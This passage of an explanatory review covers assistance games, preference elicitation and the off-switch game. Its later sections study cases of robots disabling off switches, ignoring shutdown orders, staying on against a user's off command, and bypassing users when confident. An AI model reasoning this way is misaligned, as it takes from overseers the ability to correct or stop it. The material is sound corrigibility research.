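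An assistant may not need to know much about a person's utilities to make a good decision. But the program treated every answer as correct, and the answers came from recorded utilities, so they lacked the inconsistencies of real people's answers. This may matter less than it seems, because most of the program's questions were far from the point of indifference, and people answer such questions most reliably. A new application would also need its own set of interviews to start from.

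### Planning more than one question ahead

Chajewska and colleagues chose each question as if it were the last, because calculating the value of every possible series of questions was intractable. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example where this shortcut fails. In it, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighboring outcomes, each worth about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, each worth about 0.05. The system does not know which two. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or any neighboring pair, which will produce one of its two outcomes at random.

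If the system asks nothing, each pair has an expected utility of 0.35, so it should take the safe option. If it learns that the user likes one particular outcome, two pairs are still possible, and the better bets are worth 0.725, still less than the safe option's 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that values questions one at a time asks nothing. But if the user answers truthfully, the system can identify the right pair in two or three questions and score 0.95. Subtracting 0.02 per question, as Boutilier does, leaves an expected utility of about 0.90.

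To find such sequences, Boutilier treated the whole exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utilities. The system can either ask another question, which carries a penalty, or make its decision and stop. The model also allows for mistaken answers.

Few assistants used the explicit calculation because it required too much computation. For a problem with four outcomes, the main stage took about 3.3 hours on Boutilier's computer. At the speed he reports, 20 outcomes would have taken about 38 hours. The system could do most of this in advance and then choose each question in hundredths of a second. But it could only approximate the value of each question, so it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

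Researchers working on spoken dialogue ran into the same obstacle. A telephone system that cannot be sure what a caller said faces much the same choice as DeepListener. DeepListener decided one step at a time, whereas a POMDP also accounts for how each choice will affect the rest of the conversation. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that early work on toy systems confirmed the benefits of this approach.

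Real systems have many more possible states. If callers can book a flight between any two of 1,000 airports on any day of the year, there are about 365 million possible requests. *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues) made the problem manageable by grouping requests that the system did not yet need to tell apart and planning with a simplified summary of the system's beliefs. It applied the method to tourist information. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013), a review, noted that exact solutions remained intractable.

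Looking only one step ahead is sometimes good enough. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that planning the best possible help is in general as hard as solving any POMDP over a limited number of steps. But they also showed that a simple rule works well when unwanted offers don't inconvenience the user, as when a program suggests folders for saving a file. If the assistant always makes the offer most likely to be accepted, the expected number of rejected offers is no greater than the entropy of the user's possible goals. With eight equally likely goals, that means at most three rejected offers on average. The guarantee would not cover the Office Assistant's tips, because unwanted tips did bother people.

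### Missing inputs or a faulty rule?

None of these systems is evidence against the decision rule, because none applied it with accurate probabilities and utilities to all the relevant options and still did worse than an assistant using a simpler method. The Office Assistant did not use the rule to choose its tips, and the first Electric Elves agents had no utilities to apply it to. Handing over a decision permanently and valuing questions one at a time can both fail badly because they leave out options, such as taking the decision back or asking a second question. Boutilier's system asked nonsensical questions because its estimates of their value were poor.

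There is much more evidence that the inputs were hard to get. Horvitz and colleagues needed experts and a special version of Excel, while Scerri and colleagues designed rewards for people in their own research group. Chajewska and colleagues could reuse interviews from a medical study, and Boutilier simply specified the utilities in his examples. Getting these inputs would have been much harder for a company selling software to millions of strangers, which seriously limits the method in practice even if the rule is sound.

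Computation was a limit for long dialogues, but it is a less convincing explanation for simple assistants. LookOut needs only a few multiplications to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. User annoyance doesn't explain much either, since Microsoft still included the Assistant in Office 2003, years after the first complaints.

Some assistants may also not have needed to repeat the calculation for every decision. The Electric Elves agents held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and originally used a Markov decision process to decide when to close the bidding. Scerri and colleagues noticed that the costs and the pattern of bids hardly changed from one auction to the next. They replaced the process with three lines of code that gave the human team leader a chance to decide and then let the agent choose. When they replayed the logs of three auctions, the two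 versions closed the bidding within hours of each other.

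## Why does an agent in an assistance game ask questions?

Horvitz designed LookOut to treat asking as a separate option with its own utilities. An assistance game models a human and an assistant that share one reward function, which the assistant does not fully know. Rewards are utilities that arrive step by step, and the assistant tries to maximize their expected total. A question is just another action in this model, and the assistant asks when it expects the answer to raise later rewards by more than the reward lost by asking. In several of the main experiments, though, the assistant could not ask questions in words, so those experiments test other parts of the model.

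### A hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats helping someone as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007. The user starts with a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the situation and everything the user does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing.

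The model also includes the user's policy π, which gives the probability that a user with goal g takes action a in situation s. Each action is therefore evidence about the goal, and the assistant updates its beliefs by

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(g) · π(a | s, g)

Suppose pancakes and an omelette are equally likely, and 80% of people making pancakes reach for the flour first, compared with 10% of people making an omelette. If the agent sees the user reach for the flour first, it can raise its probability of pancakes from 0.5 to about 0.89 without asking a question.

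Fern and colleagues expected most users to reveal their goals quickly in this way, so they used a shortcut to choose the assistant's actions:

H(a) = Σ P(g) · Q(a, g)

Here Q(a, g) is the expected total reward if the assistant takes action a now and then gives the best possible help with goal g. The shortcut assumes all doubt about the goal will disappear after one step, so a question gets no credit for removing that doubt. In the calendar example, with p = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, asking scores 0.8. Waiting a moment scores 0.9, because the shortcut assumes the assistant will know the answer by then anyway. The assistant therefore waits, repeats the calculation and waits again.

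The shortcut still did well when 12 computer science students at Oregon State University played two small computer games. In one, players crossed a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and the assistant tried to open the right door before each move. Depending on the version, it saved them 51% or 55% of the actions they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and knowing the goal from the start would have saved 78%. In the other game, players cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant saved 54% or 64%. For simulated players, planning a few steps ahead raised the savings in the first game from 54% to 62% but took about 80 times the computation. It hardly changed the savings in the second game.

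This suggests that watching is often enough when people's first few actions reveal their goals. Fern and colleagues left questions out of the experiments, although they thought an agent could handle questions with a little planning ahead.

### Two players with one reward

In Fern and colleagues' model, the user is part of the environment and behaves the same way whether or not the assistant understands. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human a second player, who may act differently to be understood. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's reward function from their behavior. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. The robot's fixed objective is therefore to maximize the human's reward,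 though it is uncertain about what the human finds rewarding.

The game has a set of states s, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the state changes. A parameter θ stands for what the human wants. At each step the human takes an action aᴴ, the robot takes an action aᴿ, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Both see the state and each other's actions, and both know how likely each value of θ was at the start, but only the human knows its actual value. Together they try to maximize

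E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The off-switch game, in which a robot can let a human stop it, is a small game of this kind.

Because the players share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

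Suppose every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the actual value is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the human prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, a robot that infers nearly equal preferences will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

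The robot can interpret the signal only if it knows what the human would have done if their preferences were different. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The meaning of a spoken answer depends on the policy too. "I don't mind" is good evidence of indifference from someone who usually speaks up, but weak evidence from a shy guest.

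### A question as an action

If the human follows a fixed policy, the human's reactions become part of the assistant's environment. Only θ is hidden, so the assistant faces a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this an assistance POMDP and credits the result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others.

Let b be the assistant's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each value of θ. If the assistant makes the best choices from now on, its expected total reward is

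V(b) = max [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) · V(bₒ) ]

where the maximum runs over its actions a, r is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over what it might observe next, and bₒ is its belief after observing o. To keep things short, the formula leaves out the visible state.

Asking a question is an action whose immediate reward is negative because it takes up the user's time. The next observation is the user's answer. In the calendar example at p = 0.5, if asking has an immediate reward of −0.1 and γ is 1, asking is worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for acting at once. Raiffa and Schlaifer's theory makes the same comparison, and Horvitz's thresholds are based on it. If γ is 0.95, the delay lowers the value of asking to 0.755.

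The POMDP also accounts for everything that happens after the answer, including further questions. An assistant that solved it exactly would find the pairs of questions that a one-step calculation misses, such as those in Boutilier's ring of outcomes.

So the assistant needs no rule for when to ask, but its designers must include questions among its actions and still supply the inputs that the earlier calculations needed. If the designers leave the user's time out of the reward function, the assistant has little reason to stop asking.

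### Making the pie crust first

Shah explained the examples from the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* on the podcast TalkRL. In one, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but can't talk to her while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three, so it makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

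Shah contrasts this with reward learning, in which one module works out what people want and a second then acts on the result without asking anything further. A robot built this way would have to guess the filling or leave the whole job until Alice got home. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling takes half an hour, and Alice will be home in an hour. A robot that waits to ask her before starting will serve the pie 90 minutes after she arrives, while one that makes the crust first will serve it 30 minutes after.

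In another example, a new household robot asks Alice what time she likes to eat dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Each answer would reveal something about her preferences, so a module that only learns preferences has a reason to ask all three questions. An assistant that plans its actions at the same time will ask about hiding places only if an alien landing starts to look likely. In the terms used earlier, the first robot chooses questions for their expected information gain, while the second chooses them for their value of information.

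A separate questioning phase can avoid irrelevant questions, as it did in Chajewska and colleagues' program for prenatal testing. But that program finished asking before it recommended anything, so it could not have started on part of a task, such as making the crust, and asked its remaining questions later.

The robot can also learn what Alice wants by watching her. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl while she is still working. Shah pointed out that all these examples assume an agent that always makes the best choice, and that the paper doesn't address how to build one.

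### Can anyone solve these games?

Only small assistance games are practical to solve exactly. But Fern and Tadepalli's proof of this difficulty relies on unusual cases, in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

Choosing the human's policy as well makes the problem harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an imaginary coordinator, who tells both players how to act, faces a POMDP. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it must tell the human what to do for every possible value of θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of instructions at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor while still finding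 the best policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up exact solutions and studied an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. In their game, a person builds a house in a Minecraft world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a reward of 1, and a mistake loses 1.

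PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, produced assistants that built between 0% and 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the assistants learned to build little or nothing because most of their early attempts were wrong.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. Its neural network suggests actions and estimates future reward, and it also predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of different actions, then adjusts the network toward suggesting the actions that did best in the simulations. Working with a simulated builder, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

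Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with real people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a network trained to imitate an expert assistant, and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

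The assistant could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so it never asked anything in words. Placing a block it was unsure about worked a little like asking a question, because the person could answer "no" by breaking it. The study is good evidence that an assistant can act well when it is extremely uncertain about the goal, but it doesn't show that such an assistant would choose good questions.

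### Ratings of single replies

Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a language model's replies and the model learns to produce replies they prefer. They argue that training on human feedback discourages clarifying questions because it rewards highly rated single replies, while the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation. In the calendar example, someone who scores only the first step would give a guess 0.5 and a question −0.1, even though asking leads to an expected total of 0.8. A rater who considers the later steps could score the question higher, so the problem depends partly on how raters judge.

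As an alternative, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a whole conversation as an assistance game. A language model would play a user with a task and talk to the assistant, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They didn't try this. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on ratings, partly because it is hard to rate a single action in Minecraft, such as a step to the left. Their experiment therefore doesn't test the argument about questions.

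### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that players could learn to cooperate well in a reasonable amount of time, which neither Malik and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues had proved. The proof is for a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference, which may have changed, and acts. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds, and then both see the reward.

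Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ such pairs, or about 30 billion. Their algorithms avoid searching through all of them and, in the long run, guarantee an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would earn. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the shortfall from this guarantee takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code in advance. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept.

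The guarantee answers part of the worry about computation, but it requires the human to follow a particular algorithm too. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods, but the human has to calculate good policies for both players and switch between them only rarely. Real users won't do this. The assistant also sees the exact reward after every round, whereas a calendar assistant may never find out how annoyed its user was.

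### When the model of the human is wrong

In every version of the assistance game, the robot has to predict how people behave, and a bad prediction can undo the benefits. Suppose someone who cares only about paperclips makes one paperclip and one staple out of habit. The robot infers that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the person instead of 90. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a game in which the human signals to the robot by choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The pair could learn as well as possible if the robot decoded the signals as the human intended, but could do arbitrarily badly otherwise.

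*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) reports a failure of this kind in a puzzle game with doors and keys. In one puzzle, the assistant inferred the wrong goal, and the shortcut that Fern and colleagues had used failed. Picking a goal at random, weighted by estimated probability, sometimes worked better. But in a puzzle where the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, the shortcut was safer because it kept both goals reachable.

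People may also not know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models a human who has to learn the reward function by trying things, and notes that methods that assume people already act on settled preferences can fail. If Alice has never eaten cherry pie, asking whether she would like it may be less useful than giving her a slice.

One reply to this objection is to learn the human model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways of predicting what builders do. Two models that assumed people choose almost optimally finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas people finished 25%. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 26%, and an assistant trained with this model was the one that real participants found helpful. Malik and colleagues' method also drops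 the assumption that the human is fully rational. This work makes the objection less serious for a well-defined building task, but predicting how millions of people will answer an open-ended question is much harder.

### Does a trained network weigh its questions?

The theory describes the best policy for a game, but a neural network trained in that game may not keep track of its own uncertainty. Training rewards the network for its behavior in training situations, and many internal procedures could produce that behavior. For example, a kitchen robot might learn to ask about the filling whenever someone mentions pie. It would look like a careful assistant in training, but it might still ask after Alice had left a note saying "apple", and it might guess instead of asking when she wanted an unfamiliar dish.

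AssistanceZero partly avoids this problem because its network has to predict the goal, so its designers can check those predictions. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the simulated planning after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is comparing expected utilities when it acts.

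Even so, assistance games can serve as a standard for a finished system's behavior. Developers can test whether an assistant asks more often when mistakes become more serious, and whether it stops asking when no answer would change what it does. They can also keep the calculation outside the network, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do with their language-model assistant, so that an explicit comparison determines whether the assistant asks.

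## When does an uncertain agent let a human decide?

An assistant that asks a question still makes the decision itself. It can instead let the human decide, by proposing an action that the human can allow or stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot that could act without permission would choose to do this.

A robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so a robot that values only coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and others tried to make agents corrigible by adjusting the agents' utilities. At best, they got an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

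### The game and its first theorem

The robot moves first. It can act immediately without the human's approval, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth u to the human, where u may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but has only a probability distribution over u, whereas the human knows its value.

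| | Human would allow it | Human would switch robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot proposes and waits | u | 0 |
| Robot acts at once | u | u |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if u is positive and stops it if u is negative. Theorem 1 compares waiting with the better of the robot's other two options. The difference in expected utility, which is the robot's incentive to wait, is

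Δ = min{ P(u > 0) · E[u | u > 0], P(u < 0) · E[−u | u < 0] }

The first quantity is the expected gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected loss it would risk by acting at once. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −5. The expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, so the incentive to wait is 2.

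The incentive can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as exactly analogous to the theorem that the value of information is never negative. The robot learns from the human's decision whether u is above or below zero, which is useful even if it was already 99% sure.

This works only if the human's decision depends on u. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time regardless of u, waiting in the example would be worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than acting at once.

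### When the human makes mistakes

Theorem 2 covers humans who sometimes choose wrongly. It assumes that the robot's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth u, and let π′(u) be its slope. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C)

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, this means stopping the action, and if μ is negative, it means allowing it.

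The term |μ| · P(C) is what the robot would lose on average if the human overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because the human's choices track the action's worth. The slope is large if a slightly better action is much more likely to get permission, and zero if the human ignores u. The variance multiplies the slope because the human's judgment is more useful to a robot that knows less.

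For example, suppose μ is 1 and the human misjudges the action's worth by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Gain from the human's judgment | Loss if overruled at random | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The less certain robot waits, while the more certain one acts at once. If the human made no errors, both would wait, with an incentive of 0.40 for the less certain robot and 0.08 for the more certain one.

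A robot that is certain of u gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, and it loses something if the human might choose wrongly. Sometimes people want a robot to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

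Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the assumption of a normal distribution and allowed any pattern of human error. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each of those two cases. The robot should act at once if mistaken stops would lose more expected value than correct stops would save. A human who approves too readily therefore never gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch, because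 even if the human approves everything, waiting has the same result as acting at once.

Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who errs as someone trying to minimize their own utility. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this unrealistic. They are right, but the assumption doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

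Benavoli and colleagues also describe how a sensible person can look error-prone. Someone who can't compare two options, but has to pick one, may pick differently on different days. For example, a user torn between a lunch with colleagues and an hour at the gym might accept the lunch one week and refuse it the next. An assistant that takes both answers as attempts to state a fixed preference will conclude that the user often makes mistakes and leave fewer decisions to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that robots should allow for incomplete preferences.

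### The same thresholds as in 1999

The three options in the off-switch game resemble the three that Horvitz gave LookOut, except that switching off replaces doing nothing and waiting replaces asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Fern and colleagues' model of assistance but not Horvitz's paper. Even so, the calculations are the same when the human is rational.

In the calendar example, the value of scheduling relative to doing nothing, u, is 0.8 if the user wants the meeting (probability p) and −0.8 if not (probability 1 − p). By Theorem 1, free consultation is worth 0.8 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is also the value of a truthful answer to a question.

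In the original game, asking the user doesn't lower utility. If asking lowers utility by 0.2, it is worthwhile only when 0.8 times the smaller of p and 1 − p is more than 0.2, which means p must be between 0.25 and 0.75. These are the same two thresholds that Horvitz's method gives. The thresholds would also match with other numbers, because Horvitz's method also compares asking with each of the other two options.

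Now suppose that consultation is free but the user decides wrongly with probability e. Handing over the decision is worth 0.8 × [p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e], which simplifies to 0.8(p − e). Acting at once is worth 0.8(2p − 1). Handing over is therefore better only when p is below 1 − e. An assistant that leans toward scheduling should let the user decide only if the user is more likely to be right than the assistant.

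If the user makes mistakes at rate e and consulting them also lowers the payoff by 0.2, handing over the decision is best when p is between 0.25 + e and 0.75 − e. An error rate of 10% narrows this range to 0.35–0.65, and an error rate of 25% eliminates it.

Asking the user a question and handing over the decision can have different values. The hurried user from the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the meeting. In this case, asking adds nothing to the expected score, even if it takes no time or effort. Handing over the decision lowers the expected score by 0.08, because the assistant has to accept the user's mistakes. Information that takes no time or effort to get can't hurt an agent that is able to ignore it, but a robot that waits in the off-switch game has to accept the human's decision.

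The parallel with LookOut also has limits. In the game, a robot that acts at once bypasses the human's power to stop it. When LookOut acts, it fills in an appointment that the user can save or discard, so the user still decides even if LookOut is wrong. In the game, this would be closer to proposing and waiting.

The game also gives an action the same payoff whether or not the human permitted it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a penalty for disabling the switch. With the hurried user, any penalty above 0.08 would make the assistant wait. A penalty makes sense because people may value having the final say, and because a robot that has disabled its switch is harder to correct next time, which the payoffs in a one-round game leave out.

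### Costly questions and longer games

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results hold only if getting human feedback does not itself reduce utility. If it does, even slightly, a robot that is confident enough will act without asking, as LookOut does above its upper threshold.

This is less alarming than it sounds because failing to ask for permission is different from resisting an order to stop, although the game combines them in one option. An assistant could add a lunch to the calendar without asking and still delete it, or shut down, as soon as the user says so.

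Playing for more than one round causes a more serious problem. In a single round, "don't do this" and "switch off" have the same effect. But suppose an assistant expects to help its user for another year, which would be worth 50 in total, and the user rejects a proposed lunch by pressing the off switch. If the assistant takes this to mean only that the user doesn't want the lunch, it will calculate that dropping the lunch and staying on is better for the user than obeying.

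Giving the user separate buttons for "no" and "off" would remove this excuse. A rational user who chose "off" when "no" was available must expect the assistant's future help to have negative value.

However, a year of help is harder to judge than one lunch, so the assumption that the human is rational becomes less plausible in longer games. The assistant could reduce the user's errors by asking about one small step at a time, but if each question lowers utility by 0.1, asking about 200 lunches lowers it by 20.

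Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn about u only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists conditions for the result, including that the robot has no such sources and is well calibrated, and that the human is sufficiently rational.

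Even a robot that doesn't disable its off switch has less reason to let a human decide as it learns more. If the calendar assistant reads enough old email to raise p from 0.5 to 0.99, the value of free consultation falls from 0.4 to 0.008. This drop is fine if the user wants 99 out of 100 such meetings, but dangerous if the assistant has become confident for bad reasons.

### When the robot's model is wrong

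*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this danger. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on preferences that only the human knows. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54.

The faulty robot doesn't know what the human prefers, but it calculates that the risky action is better either way, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. No instruction can change its decision, so the value of information is zero and the robot ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is about −1.

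Uncertainty didn't help because the robot was uncertain about the human's preferences but not about its own formula for turning them into utilities. Carey argues that designers can't expect the robot's uncertainty to cover every possible error, and that an off switch exists for cases where other safeguards have failed.

If designers instead program the robot to obey every shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9 in Carey's example by asking for the safe action and shutting the robot down if it does anything else. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situation where the human could give the order.

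Changing the robot's rewards doesn't reliably solve this. If shutting down earns a large reward, even a working robot shuts down and does nothing useful. If shutting down earns exactly the reward the robot expects from carrying on, tiny side effects determine what it does. In Carey's example, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch lowers its reward by 0.01, and avoids the switch if doing so raises its reward by 0.01.

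Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks an assistance game could describe such a robot, so his objection is to relying on the robot's uncertainty alone.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem for orders in general. At each step, a human gives the robot an order, and the robot can obey or do something else. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best order. Otherwise, the robot can learn what the human wants from many orders and sometimes choose a better action than the latest order calls for. For example, if a user has avoided Monday lunches for a year and then asks for one, the assistant may reasonably suspect a mistake.

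This advantage depends on an accurate model of the human's preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten possible actions. Some robots' models lacked relevant features, and others included irrelevant ones. Robots with extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. For example, an assistant whose model leaves out food allergies may treat an unusual lunch order as a mistake.

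Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether some set of preferences would make each order, taken alone, the best choice. A robot with an adequate model can nearly always find one. If the robot often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this test helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

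Carey found a gap in the test. Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. Whenever the human orders the better action, the robot records the order as the single action in its model. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test, stops obeying and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the human can no longer turn the robot off.

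Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". Carey's example shows that a robot can't always detect when it needs to follow that advice, though it doesn't undermine the advice itself.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues study what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In their main example, a user wants to delete files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

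| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A user with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from running the code, so they refuse and get 0. A user with version 2.0 expects an average of 2 and agrees. Since each version is equally likely, the overall average is 1.

In the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. The user still agrees only on version 2.0. The four combinations now score 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 7/4. The assistant gets the 3 that a cautious user would have refused, but it occasionally gets −1. So the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user for the user's own benefit, which could not happen under Theorem 1.

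The user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. If the assistant could say "this is legacy code", the user could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, or if the human already has all the relevant information that the assistant has. If instead the assistant has all the relevant information, it never needs to wait.

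Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three operating system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is always to wait, which yields a score of 1. If the user sees the whole number, always waiting yields 7/6, but running one type of code without asking yields 4/3. Allowing the assistant to send a few more messages can have the same effect. The extra information never lowers the best achievable score, but the best policy may involve less waiting.

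Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also give a reason to worry about an assistant that bypasses people only when this raises their expected score. The score may leave out things people care about, so a policy that maximizes it could be bad for them.

### Should deference depend on a calculation?

In all these games, the robot accepts human control because it calculates this will lead to better results. Several researchers think letting people stop a machine should be a separate priority.

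*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the agent's single utility function with five. In order of importance, these reward the agent for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. In a version of Garber and colleagues' game, this agent always waits when it can, no matter how confident it is or how often the human makes mistakes.

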